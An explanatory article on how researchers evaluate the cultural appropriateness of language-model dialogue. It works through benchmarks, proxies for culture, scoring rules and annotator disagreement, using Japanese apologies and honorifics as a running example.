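# How the cultural appropriateness of language model dialogue is measured

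## What is being measured, and why dialogue

In research on language models, cultural appropriateness is how well a model's reply fits the norms of the user's community in a given situation. Norms are shared expectations about how to behave or speak. Researchers measure the fit by asking members of the community, or a stand-in for them, to judge the reply. They increasingly do this with culturally grounded dialogue, which is conversation where a good reply depends on knowing and applying a particular community's norms, expressions or customs.

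*Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Japanese user who wants to telephone a grandmother in the countryside and apologise, without sounding rude, for not having visited lately. The sample reply fits the situation. It proposes *obāchan, saikin nakanaka ai ni ikenakute gomen ne* ("Grandma, I'm sorry I haven't been able to visit lately"), followed by a question about how she is and a promise to come soon.

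A reply can be just as fluent but culturally inappropriate. An invented alternative, *go-busata shite ori, makoto ni mōshiwake gozaimasen* (roughly "I offer my sincere apologies for my long silence"), is grammatically faultless, but it is how a firm writes to a client, and a grandmother who heard it on the phone might ask what was wrong. Another, *bāchan, saikin ittenai, gomen* ("Gran, haven't been lately, sorry"), is equally grammatical but too curt. In the actual test, one model's answer to the grandmother prompt was too informal, and the raters flagged it as impolite.

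Both invented replies get the register (the level of formality and politeness) wrong. Japanese builds register into its verbs. "To do" is *suru* among family and close friends, *shimasu* in most daily dealings, and *nasaru* when the person doing it is a customer or a superior. The test instructions called for honorific language (the forms that show respect), but the line that the sample reply offers the user is almost entirely in the plain style. A checker that counted honorifics would have marked the line down, but it works because Japanese families mostly speak plainly among themselves and the warmth comes from elsewhere, such as the softening *ne* at the end.

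The norm also changes over time. Japan's national language institute asked residents of the city of Okazaki in 1953, 1972 and 2008 whether one should use honorifics at home to the oldest or most senior relatives. Yokoyama (横山), in *ことばとココロと社会（その２）*, treats the answer as a probability that changes over those 55 years. So even for one question in one city, the norm is a changing share of people who hold a view.

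### Models, their size and their tuning

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model's size is its number of parameters. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, written as 8B, 70B and 405B.

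The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers train the model on enormous quantities of general material to give it a broad base of information. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, they train it further for its intended use. They may give it example answers to imitate, or ask people to judge its outputs and reward the ones they prefer. Either stage could shape how a model words an apology, because the pre-training text contains only some kinds of apology and the feedback reflects the tastes of the people who gave it.

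Models also differ in how much outsiders can inspect them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, while the maker of a proprietary model offers it only as a service and usually does not publish its size. When a large proprietary model outscores a small open-weight one on politeness, the cause could be its size, training text or tuning, and outsiders can see too little of the proprietary model to tell which. Size has also become a weaker guide to performance. According to the same survey, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

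### Country, language and culture

Culture is harder to define than nationality or language. Nationality is membership of a state, while people may share a language across states or speak different languages within one. A common working definition of culture is the way of life that distinguishes one group of people from others, but every person belongs to several such groups at once, by region, religion, class, profession and generation, and different groups matter in different situations.

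Most researchers have not tried to define culture. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found none that explicitly defined it. The papers used proxies instead: 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) reviewed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality.

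Researchers use country and language as proxies for culture for practical reasons. They can recruit participants by nationality, but not by whether they would find a particular apology stiff. Large opinion surveys such as the World Values Survey also report their results by country. Language is even easier to identify, since the user's text shows it. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the use of proxies a "wholly sensible strategy", so long as researchers say which facet of culture their data cover.

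But the proxies differ from culture itself in ways that affect the scores. In *BLEnD*, a test of everyday knowledge, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked the same questions in Korean about South Korea and about North Korea. The scores of GPT-4, the best model they tested, differed by 31.63 percentage points between the two countries, a gap that a single score for Korean would have hidden. Between Spain and Mexico, both tested in Spanish, the gap was 4.35 points.

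*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of individualist bias in models, varied the language of a prompt separately from the country it named. It could not do this for Nigeria, because English is both the country's official language and the language of the survey used for comparison. The paper also cautions that tests of this design measure how models respond to signals of a culture, not what users from that culture want.

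The language of a question can also change the cultural context of the answer. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found this by posing the same everyday requests for advice in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. A user in Nairobi who writes in English may therefore get an answer set in a different place than if they had asked in Swahili.

The newest work still uses country as a proxy for culture. *CuBEs* (2026), a set of culturally situated tests of model behaviour, does this but acknowledges that a regional baseline can hide differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity. In the grandmother case, the proxy would be "Japan". It might well give the right answer for most grandmothers, but it cannot account for a family in which the grandchildren do use honorifics.

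### From facts to conversations

The first large tests of cultural ability tested factual knowledge. *BLEnD* is a careful example. Myung and colleagues collected 500 question templates on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work ("What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?") and had people from 16 countries or regions answer them, normally five per question. The questions exist in 13 languages. Across the 16 models they tested, the average score was 79.22% for questions about the United States in English and 12.18% for questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

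*BLEnD* has two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks from four answers, and the wrong ones are mostly answers that people in other countries gave. In the short-answer format, the model writes its own reply, which counts as correct if it matches an annotator's answer. Multiple choice is easy to score because a program only has to compare letters. The short-answer format is closer to real use but harder to score, because models often wrote long sentences where the annotators had written a word or two, and the matching could miss correct answers.

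The usual way to check whether the multiple-choice and short-answer formats measure the same thing is to calculate a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they move in perfect step, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. Myung and colleagues compared scores by country and found a correlation of 0.93 between multiple-choice scores and short-answer scores averaged over English and the local language. With the short-answer questions in English alone, it was 0.98. The two formats therefore rank countries in nearly the same order, which is reassuring about *BLEnD* as a test of facts but is not evidence about conversation, because neither format includes any.

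A model can also get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 questions about 45 regions, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). The best of the 29 models tested, OpenAI's o1, got 89.6% in multiple choice, close to the human score of 92.4%. The researchers also tried ignoring the question and picking the option closest in meaning to the country's name, using software that represents words as lists of numbers. This method got 40.4% right, compared with 25% by chance.

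So they made a harder version, in which the model judges each of the four options true or false and scores only if all four judgements are correct. o1's score fell to 61.4% on this version. Some of that drop may come from the stricter scoring rather than from exposing guesswork, since a model that got each judgement right 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right on only about 61% of questions. The results on questions with more than one right answer, such as which utensils Chinese people usually eat with (chopsticks, but also spoons), are more telling. Models averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on questions with several, a gap of 28.7 points, compared with 6.1 points for people. The models tended to choose only the most typical answer.

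That tendency matters more in conversation than in a quiz, and there are hints of it in the wrong answers that Myung and colleagues had people review. When asked about food in West Java, GPT-4 often answered *seblak*, a famous local dish, whatever the question. On North Korea, 18.33% of the reviewed answers sounded unnatural because they used words found only in the South. Scoring against an answer key marks all of these as wrong without showing whether the problem was a missing fact, a stereotype or South Korean vocabulary.

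The larger gap is that a fact test never requires the model to speak to anyone. A model could correctly pick "honorifics" as the way to address a Japanese superior and still give the user the apology written for a client. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) argues that people do not usually quiz a chatbot on cultural trivia, and that the content of a good reply often stays the same across cultures while its style has to change. In one of its 48 conversations, one friend asks another what changed after a failed exam. The five possible replies all report a better study routine, but their tone ranges from boastful to humble. Annotators from eight countries chose the reply that best fitted their own norms, and models then had to choose a reply for each country.

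This test is about conversation, but it is multiple-choice and entirely in English. A model that recognises the humble reply among five might not produce it unprompted, and a test that stops after one reply leaves out whatever the user says next. In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowing cultural facts from framing them respectfully and from adapting as a conversation unfolds. They argue that only multi-turn simulations (a turn is one message from either side) or studies with users can test adaptation. For example, if the user receives the suggested apology and then adds that the grandfather died last month, a breezy "how have you been?" is no longer appropriate, and a multi-turn test can show whether the model drops it without being told.

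*CultureConverse* (2026), which covers East and Southeast Asia, uses a language model to simulate the user. The simulated user has a cultural background and a goal that the assistant cannot see, and it reveals its situation piece by piece. This gives researchers many conversations cheaply, but the artificial persona may itself be a caricature of its demographic group, a problem that earlier work on synthetic personas found. *CulSTAR* (2026) examines drift, a loss of cultural consistency in replies from turn to turn, in English and nine other languages.

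Researchers who move to conversation give up having a fixed set of correct answers. There are many acceptable ways to apologize to a grandmother, for example, so Xia and colleagues wrote no reference answers for their dialogues and instead had native speakers score each reply from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). These scores are subjective, and averaging them across raters is convenient but hides disagreement. A reply that gets 3 from everyone has the same average as one that gets 1 from half the raters and 5 from the other half, though only the second has offended anyone. The difference between 1 and 2 also may not mean the same as the difference between 4 and 5.

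To check that raters respond to the same qualities, researchers again use a correlation, this time between different raters' scores. Xia and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of 0.76, which is fairly high. But Spearman's correlation compares the order in which raters rank the replies, not the scores themselves. If one rater gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though they scored every reply differently.

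## What counts as a culturally aware answer

Two raters can give a model's apology 3 out of 5 for different reasons. One may have noticed a wrong honorific, while the other disliked the lecture on Japanese manners that came before the apology. Researchers can only interpret the score if they decided beforehand which ability they were testing, and often they did not. Nejadgholi and colleagues found that papers use "cultural awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" interchangeably, sometimes within a single paper, and proposed a distinct meaning for each term.

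One framework distinguishes cultural awareness, sensitivity and competence. Awareness means knowing facts about a culture. Sensitivity covers how the model frames those facts in its first reply, especially whether it treats one culture as the normal or superior one. Competence means adapting as the conversation unfolds. A quiz such as *BLEnD* tests only awareness.

### Where the three levels come from

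The taxonomy draws on three theories of how people communicate across cultures. Milton Bennett's Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity (1986) describes six stages in how a person experiences cultural difference: denial (not noticing differences), defence (seeing one's own culture as superior), minimisation (believing everyone is alike underneath), acceptance, adaptation and integration. Christopher Earley and Soon Ang's theory of cultural intelligence (2003) grew out of failed business postings abroad. The theory divides cultural intelligence into motivation, knowledge, behaviour and metacognition, which here means monitoring and correcting one's own interpretations. In Darla Deardorff's process model (2006), attitudes, knowledge and skills lead to internal outcomes such as empathy, and these lead to effective and appropriate communication.

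Much of this makes little sense for a language model, which may have no curiosity about foreigners to measure. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore kept only what can be observed in text. They dropped motivation, along with Deardorff's attitudes and internal outcomes. They kept Bennett's stages, which are worldviews, by treating them as ways of talking. Denial can appear as "people everywhere are basically the same", and defence as "our way is more advanced". They also kept part of metacognition, since a model can hedge or revise an earlier interpretation in writing.

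They then regrouped what remained into awareness, sensitivity and competence. Awareness covers the knowledge components. Sensitivity covers most of Bennett's stages and Deardorff's emphasis on appropriateness. Competence covers Bennett's adaptation stage, the behaviour and metacognition components of cultural intelligence, and Deardorff's skills and outward results. This lets a rater judge whether the wording is respectful without having to decide whether the model respects anyone.

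### One apology at three levels

In the paper's main example, a user from Japan asks for help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. The invented replies below show what a rater might pass or fail.

A rater would pass a reply on awareness if it suggested *mōshiwake arimasen deshita* (a formal "I am very sorry") and advised putting the apology before any explanation. A reply would fail if it suggested *gomen ne*, which suits a friend, or if it made up a custom or applied a Korean one.

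A reply can get all of this right and still fail on sensitivity. For example, it might give the correct phrase but add that Japanese offices are still very hierarchical, and that a frank talk between equals would be healthier. This is a polite form of Bennett's defence stage, because it ranks the user's workplace below others. A reply that says "Don't worry, deep down every colleague just wants honesty" is an example of minimisation. A reply that passes might say that many people would choose the formal phrase, but that the lighter, still polite *sumimasen deshita* may sound more natural if the two people usually talk casually.

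Testing competence requires a second turn. Suppose the user adds that the colleague, though older, joined the firm two years after them, and that they go drinking together most Fridays. In many Japanese firms the year of joining affects who defers to whom, so this weakens the case for deferring to the colleague because of age. A competent reply would revise the draft, probably towards the lighter phrase. A reply that repeats the formal apology fails, even if it opens with "Thanks, that's helpful context!" Japanese speakers might well disagree about how far to lighten the apology, so a rater should accept a range of wordings and fail only a reply that ignores the new information.

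A model can recall a cultural convention without applying it in its answers. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models used the user's local units of measurement in conversations with varying amounts of cultural cues. The models could infer the user's background and recall the right convention, but they often failed to use it unless the prompt told them to take these steps in sequence. Units are among the easiest conventions to adapt to, because people rarely dispute which ones a country uses.

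### When a true statement fails

Nejadgholi and colleagues accept that "Japanese workplaces value formality" is accurate, but object to presenting it as a universal rule because regions, generations and organisations differ. The sentence contains no "some" or "most", so a reader can easily take it to cover every workplace, including the user's. Advice based on it would be bad for a user who works in a ten-person design studio where everyone goes by nicknames.

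In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) identify generalising language by checking whether a reply names a group, uses a grammatical form typical of generalisations (such as a plural without "some" or "many"), and attributes a lasting trait to the whole group. The workplace sentence meets all three conditions. It would still count if "usually" were added, because their list includes generalisations with such adverbs. The automated version of this check flags too much, as human annotators accepted only 71% of the cases in which the language model doing the checking had found generalising language.

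The better test of a culturally aware answer is whether evidence about the person changes the advice. A disclaimer does not help much, because a reply can note that every workplace is different and then give the same stiff apology it would have given anyway.

Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, tried this with health questions. They created 60 personas from six cultures and randomly decided whether each persona holds (+1) or does not hold (−1) each cultural value. A persona's attitude to a norm is the average of its scores on the values behind that norm. For example, the norm that an Afghan patient may hesitate to ask questions rests on respect for authority and politeness. A persona who holds both values follows the norm, one who holds neither avoids it, and one who holds only one averages zero and counts as neutral. The tested model is given earlier conversations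 that reveal these attitudes without stating the persona's nationality, and then answers a health question.

When the persona followed a norm, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since succeeded, accommodated the persona's choice only 6.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% when the persona avoided a norm. The second rate was already 47.3% when the model was given no earlier conversation, so most of it probably comes from generic Western advice that happens to suit people who do not follow the norms, rather than from resistance to stereotyping. A model can avoid stereotypes by ignoring culture, so a test needs both rates. Even when the prompt spelled out the persona's norms, the rate for norms the persona followed was only 22.2%.

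The exact rates deserve little weight. GPT-5.2 also generated the conversations, wrote the scoring checklists and did the scoring. On a sample of 50 responses, it agreed with two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while they agreed with each other 74% of the time. The gap between following and avoiding is still probably too large for scoring errors alone to explain. Varadarajan and colleagues also use "cultural sensitivity" differently from the taxonomy, to mean the rate of following norms, which has little to do with respectful framing.

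### Judging the explanation

Another way to separate understanding from a lucky guess is to have the model explain its answer. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) calls this "thick" evaluation, after the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's term for descriptions that interpret what an act means in its context. The model labels a behaviour as acceptable or not, as it would in a "thin" test, but also writes a few sentences of reasoning, which GPT-5 scores from 0 to 1. *CURE* tested ten models released in 2024 and 2025.

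| Criterion | What the explanation must do | Range of model scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Include every essential element of the norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | Give the norm of the relevant subgroup, not just the broad one | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | Interpret correctly what a symbol means in that culture | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

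For the apology, specificity would mean advice that fits this kind of workplace, not just Japan in general. Connotation would matter if the reply suggested bringing a box of sweets, which can signal a serious offence and might alarm a colleague who had barely noticed the mistake.

Vo and Koyejo conclude that the criteria measure independent skills and that thin tests overestimate competence, but their evidence for both is weaker than it seems. They scored each criterion on a different dataset, so low specificity scores might only mean that the specificity questions were harder. If thin tests overestimated competence, models should score higher on them, but on a measure that gives each answer category equal weight, models averaged 0.67 in the thin setting and 0.74 in the thick one. The low coverage and specificity scores still show that explanations left out parts of the norm.

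Specificity also does not fully protect against stereotypes. "Nurses in Osaka apologise formally" is narrower than a claim about Japan, but it still generalises about a group, and a rater who compares replies with a written norm might reward it. Specificity works best alongside coherence, which measures whether the reply used the available information about this particular person.

### Cultures that no test covers

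All of these criteria assume that somebody has written the norm down. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) that written norms can never be enough, because people belong to so many overlapping groups that no test set could cover every culture. A model that does well on a test set has shown knowledge of the cultures in it, but may still be unable to cope with a new one.

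Saha and colleagues use a thought experiment adapted from one by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of two pairs of friends from patterns alone. Then a third pair arrives, with a shared past that the octopus has never observed. It could refuse to serve them, which would be unfair. It could bluff with the old patterns, as models do when they hallucinate about poorly represented cultures. It could go back to learning at fixed intervals, which Saha and colleagues compare to fine-tuning models on new cultural datasets, but new pairs can arrive at any time. The best strategy is to notice that the pattern has changed, keep the conversation going and learn the new pattern quickly, an ability they call meta-cultural competence.

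Cultural awareness has two components. Variational awareness means that the system has a sense of how much a practice varies, even if it does not know each local version. Explication and negotiation means that the system makes clear what it does not know about the user's culture and learns it with as little input from the user as possible.

Saha and colleagues illustrate variational awareness with driving. People drive on the left in about a third of countries and on the right in the other two thirds. Uncertainty about the side can be measured as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each answer. H is 0.92 when the country is unknown and 0 when it is known, since each country uses only one side. A variationally aware model should likewise become more certain when the question names a country.

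Saha and colleagues tried this on the 8B version of Llama 3.1, with 125 everyday questions about China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. They compared the model's uncertainty on each question with its uncertainty on a version without the country's name. Naming the country reduced uncertainty on 48% of the questions about India and the United States, 40% of those about China and Kenya, and 24% of those about Iran. The model's knowledge does not explain this pattern, because it answered more of the questions about Iran correctly (44%) than of those about the United States (36%). With 25 questions per country, only the result for Iran is clearly distinguishable from noise, and Saha and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration. The method also requires the model's internal probabilities, which closed models do not provide.

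A deeper difficulty in moving from driving to apologies is that people within a country differ in how they apologise. Naming Japan should make a model more certain about how to apologise to an older colleague, but not completely certain. If its uncertainty fell to zero, it would have learned a stereotype. Measuring this properly would require data on how much people within each country vary, and Saha and colleagues hoped to depend less on this kind of local data.

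Nejadgholi and colleagues regard their taxonomy as complementary to this proposal, and the two fit together fairly well. In the taxonomy, competence mostly means responding to cues the user supplies, while meta-cultural competence includes noticing when a cue is missing. In the apology example, that might mean asking whether the older colleague is also senior in the firm. But a model can only ask this if it already knows that an older colleague may not be senior and that the difference matters. Models therefore still need awareness of particular cultures, even if the eventual goal is the ability to handle new ones.

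*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that covers questions that don't state the relevant culture. It assesses whether a model detects that a question depends on culture, identifies which culture is relevant, and then answers well. If someone asks how to disagree with their boss without saying where, the model should ask for context. The recommended follow-up is less careful, because it suggests direct debate for a Dutch user and an indirect approach for a Japanese one. By Nejadgholi and colleagues' standard, it would need to allow for differences among bosses within each country.

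### The outsider's view

Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge that their source theories come mainly from workplaces, education and the adjustment of expatriates, so the theories describe someone entering an unfamiliar culture. But the user in their example is Japanese and is asking about a Japanese colleague. A respectful explanation of why hierarchy matters in Japan could score well on awareness and sensitivity while telling this user nothing new. Bennett also originally worked with American subjects, and researchers dispute whether his stages apply to Japanese people. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest involving communities and using evaluators with lived experience of the culture.

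Models also sometimes write as outsiders to a culture. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five models from 2023 and 2024 write scripts for a reporter interviewing local people. On average, the reporter sounded like an insider in over 88% of the scripts set in the United States. GPT-4o's reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5% of the American scripts, 42% of the Chinese ones and 73% of those set in Papua New Guinea.

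Sounding like an insider is not enough to make an answer culturally aware. Pawar and colleagues found that replies with an insider's stance were also more likely to contain empathy and validation, and they warn that raters may mistake a warm, human tone for cultural nuance. Part of this link may be an artefact, because the same small model judged both qualities and phrases such as "I understand" can count towards each. The warning still makes sense for human raters, who could easily rate a friendly but wrong apology too generously.

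The taxonomy paper also describes its taxonomy as not exhaustive and its levels as overlapping. For example, it lists Havaldar and colleagues' conversation test as a test of competence, although the test only has the model choose one reply and never requires it to revise that reply.

### Signs a rater can look for

Rubrics for assessing people do not transfer directly to chatbot replies. One from Utah State University distinguishes "partial" from "surface" understanding and grades students' empathy. A rater of chatbot replies has only the text, so the questions should be about what the text visibly includes or omits.

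For a single reply:

- Are the cultural facts correct, with no invented customs and none borrowed from a neighbouring culture?
- Does the suggested wording follow the reply's own advice? A reply can recommend formal Japanese in English and then draft something casual. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) argues that evaluations often neglect norms embedded in the language itself.
- Does any sentence give a whole group a lasting trait, as in "Japanese workplaces value formality"?
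- Does the reply treat one culture's way as normal or more advanced, or deny that there is a difference?
- Does the advice depend on the details the user gave? If it would read the same for a younger colleague, it probably does not.
- If the reply suggests a gesture, gift or set phrase, is it right about how the other person would take it?
- Where the answer turns on something the user has not mentioned, does the reply ask about it or cover the main possibilities?
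- Would the reply still pass without its expressions of sympathy?

For a whole conversation:

- After the user reveals something relevant, does the advice itself change, or does the model only acknowledge the information?
- Does the model correct its earlier wrong assumptions without a further prompt?
- Does it still use the information several turns later?
- Does it accommodate the user both when they follow a norm and when they reject it?
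- Does the respectful framing last, including after the user disagrees?
- How many questions did the user have to answer before the advice fitted, and did the model ask for anything they had already said?

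## Whose norms set the standard when speakers disagree

Two raters from the same Japanese town can agree that every fact in a reply is correct but disagree about whether a grandchild should use honorifics with a grandmother. The Okazaki surveys treated that norm as the share of residents who followed it. If 60% of a community would use honorifics, a test that accepts only that answer marks the other 40% as wrong about their own families. A model that always recommends honorifics then gets full marks, even though its advice would sound stiff to that 40%.

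Several well-known tests of culture treat the majority vote as the correct answer. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found six among the 20 they examined in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*. They object that this discards disagreement as noise, whereas anthropologists see it as a normal part of any culture. They also criticise the assumption that a few annotators can represent a whole group.

Speakers still disagree when norms are recorded by region instead of by country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people in each of five Indian regions the same 611 questions about everyday life, and recorded a regional answer only if at least four of the five agreed. No region had an answer to 96 of the questions. All five regions had an answer to 132, but the answers matched across regions on only 52 of those (39.4%). The most common gift for new parents, for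 example, was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West. Because "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers, 39.4% probably understates how much the regions share. But a looser rule for comparing regions would not resolve disagreement within them. In the East, participants agreed on only 276 of the 515 questions that had an answer in at least one region.

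People may also do one thing and consider another appropriate. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave 200 people in five countries situations in which a local norm conflicts with a personal preference, such as waiting for the host to start when you would rather eat while the food is hot. They asked each person what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians said they would allow themselves more freedom than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans said they would allow themselves less. The differences were modest, but a test should still specify which of these questions its raters answered.

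The same study found that participants agreed least about situations set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more nuance at home and use simpler schemas for places they don't know. If so, a panel of outsiders could agree more than a panel of insiders because the outsiders share a stereotype.

### The average member

One possible standard is what a typical member of the community would do. *KALAHI* (Montalan, Ngui and colleagues, 2024) uses this standard in a test of 150 situations in Filipino, which four native speakers wrote and 17 others helped to revise. In one situation, a nine-year-old at a family reunion asks what to do when a grandmother holds out her hand. The best answer is to take it gently and place it against one's forehead, a greeting called *mano*, and one of the wrong answers is to shake it.

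Three other native speakers then chose the answer that they thought an average Filipino would choose. They picked the intended answer 89.1% of the time. All three picked it in 111 situations, two in 31 and one in the remaining eight. The best of the nine models tested, SeaLLMs 3 7B Chat, scored 46.0%, compared with 24.3% for guessing. All nine were small open-weight models, and newer ones have since replaced them.

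The revision process showed that some disagreement comes from missing context. Participants said the best answer often depended on the person's income, religion or closeness to the others involved. Montalan and colleagues added such details, which increased the number of prompts from 84 to 150. Adding details might also help with the apology to an older colleague, since raters who disagree about the formal phrase may be picturing different colleagues.

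But the "average Filipino" in this test is narrower than the name suggests, because it reflects people who had spent most of their lives in Metro Manila. Typical behaviour is also not always good advice. In another situation, a parent who is not rich asks how to help an eight-year-old with severe flu. Montalan and colleagues judged Llama 3.1's advice to go to hospital culturally irrelevant, because many families can't afford hospital care and would not think of it first. That may accurately describe what parents do, but as a standard for advice about a seriously ill child it seems wrong to medically informed readers and probably to many Filipino parents. These parents might prefer a reply that explained which symptoms justify the expense.

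A large survey gives a more reliable average than three people's guesses at what the average is. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings from more than 25,000 people, mostly students, in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

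The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real averages did. They also poorly predicted which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with a correlation between estimated and real averages across societies of only 0.23 to 0.33 for the average scenario. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's US estimates were the second closest to its ratings. However, these default ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers.

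### A range of accepted replies

An average hides how widely people's views spread around it. Havaldar and colleagues tried to keep some of that spread in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, the test that includes the friends discussing a failed exam. With advice from four professors who study culture and communication, they chose six kinds of situation and gave each a scale of style:

- insistence to yielding, as when a grandparent offers a child some apple pie
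- pride to shame, as when a parent describes a career setback
- politeness to rudeness, as when a boss criticises an employee's slides
- directness to indirectness, as when someone tells a neighbour that a storm has damaged their shared roof
- gratitude to expectation, as when someone asks a friend to pick up groceries
- self-disclosure to secrecy, as when a husband talks to his wife about stress at work

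The researchers combined each situation with eight relationships (husband and wife, parent and child, grandparent and grandchild, boss and employee, coworkers, friends, neighbours, and strangers) to make 48 conversations. For each conversation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote an opening line and five replies with the same content in different styles. The grandparent's replies, for instance, range from "You must take a slice of it right now!" to "You may have a slice if you'd like." The researchers checked all 240 replies and edited about 30.

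Twenty-four annotators, three from each of eight countries, chose the most appropriate reply for the culture they grew up in. Eight, including all three Americans, were volunteers from the researchers' university, and the other 16 came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Some of their choices, such as a Dutch preference for directness, fit earlier research. Others depended on the relationship between the speakers, with Indian annotators favouring more gratitude at work than in the family. Nigerian annotators favoured insistence when offering food in every kind of relationship.

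Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since succeeded, then chose a reply for each country.

| Country | Average accuracy | Lowest model | Highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| America | 64.2% | 56.3% | 70.8% |
| Netherlands | 63.8% | 56.3% | 72.9% |
| Nigeria | 58.8% | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| China | 55.8% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Mexico | 55.8% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Japan | 52.1% | 45.8% | 60.4% |
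| Korea | 52.1% | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| India | 49.2% | 43.8% | 54.2% |

(The averages for China and Korea differ slightly from the published ones, which do not match the individual models' scores.)

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. That may be true, but their scoring rule makes it hard to tell.

The rule numbers the replies from 1 to 5 along the scale and calculates an accepted range for each country and conversation:

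accepted range = μ ± 0.674σ

Here μ is the mean of the annotators' choices and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean. If a large population's choices followed a bell curve, this range would contain the middle half of them. The researchers round both ends to whole numbers and count any reply in between as correct.

Suppose the three annotators choose replies 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the range is 1.33 to 2.67, which rounds to 1 through 3. Three of the five replies count as correct, and a model that picks at random scores 60%. Other choices give very different results:

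| Annotators' choices | Range before rounding | Replies counted as correct | Score for a random pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 to 2.00 | 2 | 20% |
| 2, 2, 3 | 1.94 to 2.72 | 2, 3 | 40% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.33 to 2.67 | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.65 to 4.35 | 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| 1, 1, 5 | 0.78 to 3.89 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% |

When the three annotators choose 1, 3 and 5, the formula counts two of their answers as wrong. When they choose 1, 1 and 5, it counts replies 2, 3 and 4 as correct although nobody chose them. The formula works reasonably well if opinions cluster around a middle, but not if a community is split between two customs. If half the families in a town press food on guests and the other half consider that rude, a half-hearted offer may please neither group.

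The rule also affects comparisons between countries, because guessing scores higher when a country's annotators disagree more. If the accepted range usually contained three replies for America and two for India, guessing would score 60% and 40%. Relative to guessing, the models would then do better on India than on America, because their 49.2% for India would be about 15% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while their 64.2% for America would be about 10% of the way.

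The 15-point gap could equally understate the models' real disadvantage in India. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of whether replies are safe and appropriate, found much lower agreement among annotators in India than in Singapore or Bangladesh. If the Indian annotators in *Culturally-Aware Conversations* also disagreed more than the Americans, guesses would score higher for India and inflate the models' results there. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* doesn't report what guessing would score in each country, so its ranking is weak evidence of a Western advantage.

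Each score is also based on little data. The 15-point gap between America and India is about seven conversations out of 48, and three people can't represent the regional differences that Madhusudan and colleagues found. The researchers used only English text, partly because they could check it themselves. Japanese and Korean annotators therefore judged politeness without the verb forms that express much of it in their own languages.

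Researchers could easily keep the idea of a range without the formula. Annotators could mark every reply they would accept, and researchers could score each reply by how many annotators accepted it. They would still need to publish the score that guessing would get.

### Consensus inferred from agreement

Averages and ranges give every annotator equal weight. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, instead uses the pattern of people's answers to estimate whose answers deserve more weight. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) explains the method with questions about tennis. Tennis players will mostly agree with each other because they know the answers, while people who don't play will guess and agree less. A researcher who knows nothing about tennis could therefore identify the players by their agreement and give their answers more weight.

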